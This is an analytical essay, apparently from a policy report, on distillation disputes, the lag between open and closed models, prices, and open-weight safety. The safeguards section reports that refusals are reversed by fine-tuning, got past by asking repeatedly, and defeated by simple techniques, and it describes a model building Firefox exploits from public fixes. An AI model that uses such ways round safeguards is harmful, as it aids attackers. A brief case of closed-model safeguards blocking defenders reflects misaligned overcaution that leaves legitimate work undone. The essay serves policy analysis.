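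Lambert therefore objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it makes an ordinary method sound criminal. bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of Lambert's post, says a broad crackdown would probably hurt Western academics, smaller companies and developers of open models, while the Chinese companies it was aimed at would carry on. Academics and small companies have fewer lawyers and more to lose from an uncertain rule, so the concern is reasonable even if Congress intends to punish only fraud.

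Fedasiuk and Lambert agree on the main distinction but disagree about whether the government can punish one side of it without hurting the other. That depends partly on the type of sanction. Placing Moonshot on the Entity List, as Hansen favours for the developers involved, would restrict American exports to the company. Treasury sanctions could instead prohibit Americans from dealing with Moonshot, which might leave it unclear whether they could still use Kimi's published weights. Cautious companies would probably stop using them.

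Fraud is also hard to prove, because the evidence comes mainly from companies that say they are its victims and that compete with the accused. A rule could require the government to show false identities or deliberate evasion, and let the accused respond. That would fit Fedasiuk's argument and answer much of Lambert's. A high number of requests alone would be weak evidence, because large customers also send many.

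### Can companies that trained on public data object?

The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft, since both built their models on other people's writing. This is a good objection to the claim that outputs are stolen property. AI companies have long argued that training on published text without the author's permission is legitimate because the model learns from the text and doesn't replace it. The same argument applies to a student model that learns to solve puzzles from Claude's solutions. The companies could respond that the student competes with Claude, but writers can raise the same objection to Claude competing with them.

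The companies have a stronger case when they complain about broken agreements. A customer accepts terms before using Claude, whereas most people who publish web pages never made an agreement with their readers. But many websites also had terms against automated copying, and a company that ignored those can hardly insist that others obey its own. Fake identities are a clearer difference, because a developer who creates thousands of false accounts has deceived the provider, however the provider collected its own data.

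On safety grounds, if copying a model's ability to attack software is dangerous, it is just as dangerous when the original developer trained on books without permission. The objection therefore weakens the claim to own a model's outputs but does little to undermine the case for acting against fraud or the copying of dangerous capabilities.

### Inkling and the missing American route

According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning. Kimi's license allowed this, but the terms for closed models such as GPT and Claude would have prohibited using their outputs in the same way.

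Small developers face the same choice. In the earlier invented example, the teacher generated 80 million tokens for 1,000 demonstrations, which at November prices would cost $3,200 from Claude Fable 5.2 or $40 from Claude Haiku 5.5. Many small companies could afford either, so permission is a bigger obstacle than price. They may instead use an American open model such as gpt-oss-120b, so their lawful options aren't limited to Chinese models. But the strongest open teachers are Chinese, and no open teacher can help with problems that only closed models can solve.

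Sequoia, a venture capital firm, describes the result as an indirect route for American technology. Chinese developers allegedly learn from US closed models without permission, then publish open models that US companies may lawfully learn from. By one count that Sequoia cites, Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That leaves many Western developers dependent on new Chinese releases, and Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

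Sequoia proposes that US developers sell the right to train on their models' outputs. Only verified companies from the United States and allied countries could buy it, and developers would meter and audit its use. Developers could offer models somewhat behind their newest ones and withhold sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. If developers didn't create this market voluntarily, the government could eventually make selling the right a condition of large federal contracts.

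The plan would give lawful developers a direct way to train on a closed model's outputs and let providers earn money from distillation. Its restrictions also address part of the safety concern, though a student model could still lack its teacher's safeguards. Price is a harder problem. If a customer trains a private model, the provider loses at most that customer's future spending, but if the customer publishes the weights, the provider could lose many other customers too. Providers would probably charge far more for the right to publish than a small developer could pay. Sequoia wants the rights to cover both uses, but a voluntary market seems much more likely to produce private models than open ones.

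## How fast does frontier capability reach open models, and what follows?

The best open models usually reach a given score 3 to 7 months after the first closed model, depending on the test. Models that run on one consumer machine take longer, about 6 to 12 months according to a 2025 estimate. With such short lags, customers have more competing models to choose from, but attackers also get capable models that no company can monitor or withdraw.

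### Measuring the lag

Suppose an open model comes out on day *D* with a score of *S*, and *T* is the first day on which a closed model scored at least *S*. The lag at release is

lag = *D* − *T*

Raschka applied this to a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

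Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. If Kimi had scored no higher than Fable 5, its lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64. The lag can also be measured only after an open model catches up, so nobody can know yet how long open models will take to reach Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months, up from three in October 2025. The lags of individual models are much less certain. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score of 151.6 (uncertainty range 148.4 to 159.3). At the bottom of that range, it would have been more than eight months behind GPT-5, and at the top, it would have beaten GPT-5.4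 Pro, then six weeks old. The range probably overstates the uncertainty, because some errors affect all the models' scores in the same way.

Epoch found that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch measured the lag from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release was nearer four or five months.

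The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, also estimate GLM-5.2's lag. The table shows how much that lag depends on the test.

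| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

One of the simulated attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers these long tests weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but the results fit a broader pattern in which open models do worse on long, varied work than on short tasks.

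### Why the true gap may be larger

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. A developer who knows which tests customers look at can choose training demonstrations that resemble them, which raises scores on those tests more than it raises general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Raschka's figures, Kimi's gap would be about six months rather than 93 days.

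Evidence from practical work is similar. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) asked why Kimi had drawn a mixed reaction despite "such incredible benchmarks".

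One error works in the other direction and can make open models look weaker than they are. People who run private tests often use a hosting company to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer. This makes the tests harder for developers to train for, but some hosts run open models with faults that lower their scores.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so including unreleased models would widen the gap. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to everyone. If a developer has a model for three months before releasing it, open models are three months further behind that developer than the published figure shows. But open developers also have models before they publish them. Lambert was discussing reactions to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 25 October, ten days before anyone could download it, so part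 of its 64-day lag came from Moonshot's decision about when to publish.

### The lag on one consumer machine

Kimi and GLM are far too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One small model in its data, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI's o1 had passed almost eight months before. On the Intelligence Index of the time, the lag was six months.

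Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its estimate is also old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to late October 2026, contains no newer one. Both small and closed models have improved greatly since, so the lag could have moved either way. A new estimate would also depend on the test used, as Qwen3.8 27B's fall on the newer Intelligence Index showed.

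Different users need different figures.

| User | Relevant lag | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company that rents servers or uses a hosting company | best open model of any size | 93 days (Dec. 2026) |
| Public body that rules out Chinese models | best American open model | 177 days (Dec. 2026) |
| School or clinic with one desktop machine | best model for one consumer graphics card | 6–12 months (Aug. 2025) |
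| Team defending a network | best open model at cyber tasks | 6–7 months (Oct. 2026) |

These lags matter little to a developer with one narrow task and a verifier, because a small model trained for that task may already match closed models on it.

Attackers can also use models too large for a home computer. Saxe notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 runs on eight data-centre graphics cards. That is too much hardware for most hobbyists, but a criminal group could easily rent it, so defenders should plan around the lag for large open models.

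### Prices and the reward for research

Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, which should also limit what closed developers can charge for similar work. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are based on list prices, and AISI compared the open models with older closed ones, so a newer, cheaper closed model might have narrowed the difference.

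The overall effect of open models on prices is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and attributes this to competition and efficiency. Closed developers also compete with one another, so prices would have fallen somewhat even without open models.

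Lower prices may slow progress for everyone. According to the free-riding argument, a developer who spends billions on a frontier model needs time to earn the money back. If others can soon offer similar ability, partly by training on the first developer's outputs, they get much of the benefit without paying for the research. Investors then have less reason to fund the next model.

The argument depends on more than the lag. Suppose a model costs *R* to develop and sells for *N* months. It earns *m* a month above its running costs until an open model matches it after *L* months, then *q* a month. It pays for itself if

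*mL* + *q*(*N* − *L*) > *R*

In an invented example, a developer must earn $3 billion (*R*) within 12 months (*N*) to break even, and it earns $500 million a month (*m*) until an open model catches up. If its earnings then drop to zero, it makes only $2 billion with a four-month lag and loses money, but makes $3.5 billion with a seven-month lag. If it still earns $200 million a month after the open model catches up, it makes $3.6 billion even with a four-month lag.

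Customers have so far kept paying for closed models, as those models' large share of use on OpenRouter in 2025 showed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion. It also argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If this is right, closed developers' past revenue, earned when open models were weaker, is poor evidence of what they will earn from now on.

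Closed developers can also release a better model before the old one loses its value. Open-weight models reached the level of Fable 5.1 on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within days. Customers who need the best model therefore still have a reason to pay for a closed one. Competition from open models mainly affects older and cheaper closed models, for which customers have more substitutes.

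Another reply is that open models can catch up without copying closed ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to the short lag. If open developers rely mostly on their own research, they are competing in the ordinary way, and stricter rules on distillation would do little to lengthen a closed developer's lead.

Free-riding may hurt open developers more than closed ones, because open developers give away the product itself. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert expects fewer organisations to publish near-frontier weights because of frontier training costs and pressure to earn money from models. Lambert proposes that several companies fund open models jointly. Without some such arrangement, the lag could grow because developers stop publishing, even if they remain just as capable.

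### Who controls the models

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Open weights work against this because no company or government can switch off every copy. The June order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a concrete example of that advantage. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, contrasts the order with Washington's stated aim of making American AI the default for its allies.

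Open weights give outside organizations more control over how models are used than over how they are developed. A hospital can decide how to run GLM-5.3, for example, but a handful of companies still choose which models to build.

People who want to restrict open weights object to the same property. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that open-weight models are by design outside centralised control, so nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

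### Safeguards on a downloaded model

A provider that hosts a model can screen requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. These measures have no effect on a copy that someone else runs. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes this its main objection to safety plans that depend on keeping bad actors away from a model.

Developers can train open models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Ren and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics can weaken a model's refusals.

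An attacker often doesn't need to fine-tune the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers asked again. A model that refuses 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts. A hosting provider could notice the repeated requests and close the account, but no provider monitors a model running on a private machine.

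Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Independent tests of GLM-5.2 also found weak safeguards, though they differ on how weak. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed. It found that they allowed help with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models.

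### How much extra harm?

A model that can help an attacker doesn't necessarily increase the number of successful attacks. The extra harm from publishing it is the harm that occurs with the model available, minus the harm attackers would have caused without it, using their own skills, closed models and older open ones.

The clearest evidence of new danger comes from an experiment on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can read it and try to work out the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this. It built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user could have lost saved passwords and files just by opening a web page prepared for the attack.

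The model made it cheap to exploit the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and reduced the skill required, though skilled people could already do this. The experiment doesn't show how many criminals would exploit the delay. An attacker must still lure victims to the page and profit from what they steal. Mozilla could remove much of the danger by shortening the delay.

Lambert's view of the risk changed somewhat during October 2026. In *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken* (Interconnects, 6 October), Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become an open model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of greater harm. Lambert expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

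A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being a cyber expert. Lambert conceded that "fine" may understate an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe.

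The October disclosures are weak evidence against open models in particular. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find the most serious flaw, which was in the web programming language PHP. The researchers were trying to get the flaw fixed.

Lambert's original argument has a different weakness. By August, defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for four months, and Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic's partners had used such access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done. A quiet first month for GLM-5.3 may therefore show that the delay helped. A month is also a short time to detect break-ins that attackers try to hide.

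### What defenders and researchers gain

Defenders can use open models too. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes a cyberattack on a software company that users of a closed model set off by accident. Safeguards kept other closed models from helping with the defence, so the defenders used an open model. A hosted model often can't distinguish a defender from an attacker, because both may ask how a piece of malicious code works. With an open model, defenders don't need a provider's approval and can keep sensitive records in-house.

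Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a related argument about software. Only one organisation can find and fix a flaw in closed code from the inside, while AI helps attackers discover it from the outside. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument works only if somebody repairs the flaws, and a volunteer who maintains a small project may receive more reports than one person can handle.

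Open weights let researchers run some experiments that they couldn't run on a closed service, such as Emami and colleagues' probes of a planning model's internal numbers. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Outsiders can also test an open model's safeguards without the developer's permission and publish what they find, as several groups did with GLM-5.2.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on speed. Defenders have to fix every flaw and get every user to install the updates, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. The lag before open models catch up gives defenders time to do this first, using the best closed models. But *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is already too late to restrict these abilities to well-meaning users, which makes faster repair more urgent than tighter limits on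 access.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Better tests could establish how long the lag is, and records of real attacks could show how often criminals use open models and whether they would have succeeded without them. Whether short lags reduce research spending is harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same industry without open models. Much of the existing evidence comes from companies that sell closed models or promote open ones. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

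Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth $200 million and has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so someone who weighs only averages would publish the model. Someone who gives rare disasters triple weight would count that loss as $300 million and decide against publishing. The benefits and losses may also fall on different people, and we can't determine by measurement how much risk to impose on one group for another's gain.

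People also disagree about whom to trust with control. A hospital in Kenya may value independence from both Washington and Beijing more than protection against misuse, while a security agency may have the opposite priority. Anthropic, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but deciding which capabilities to withhold means judging both how dangerous they are and who should have the authority to decide.
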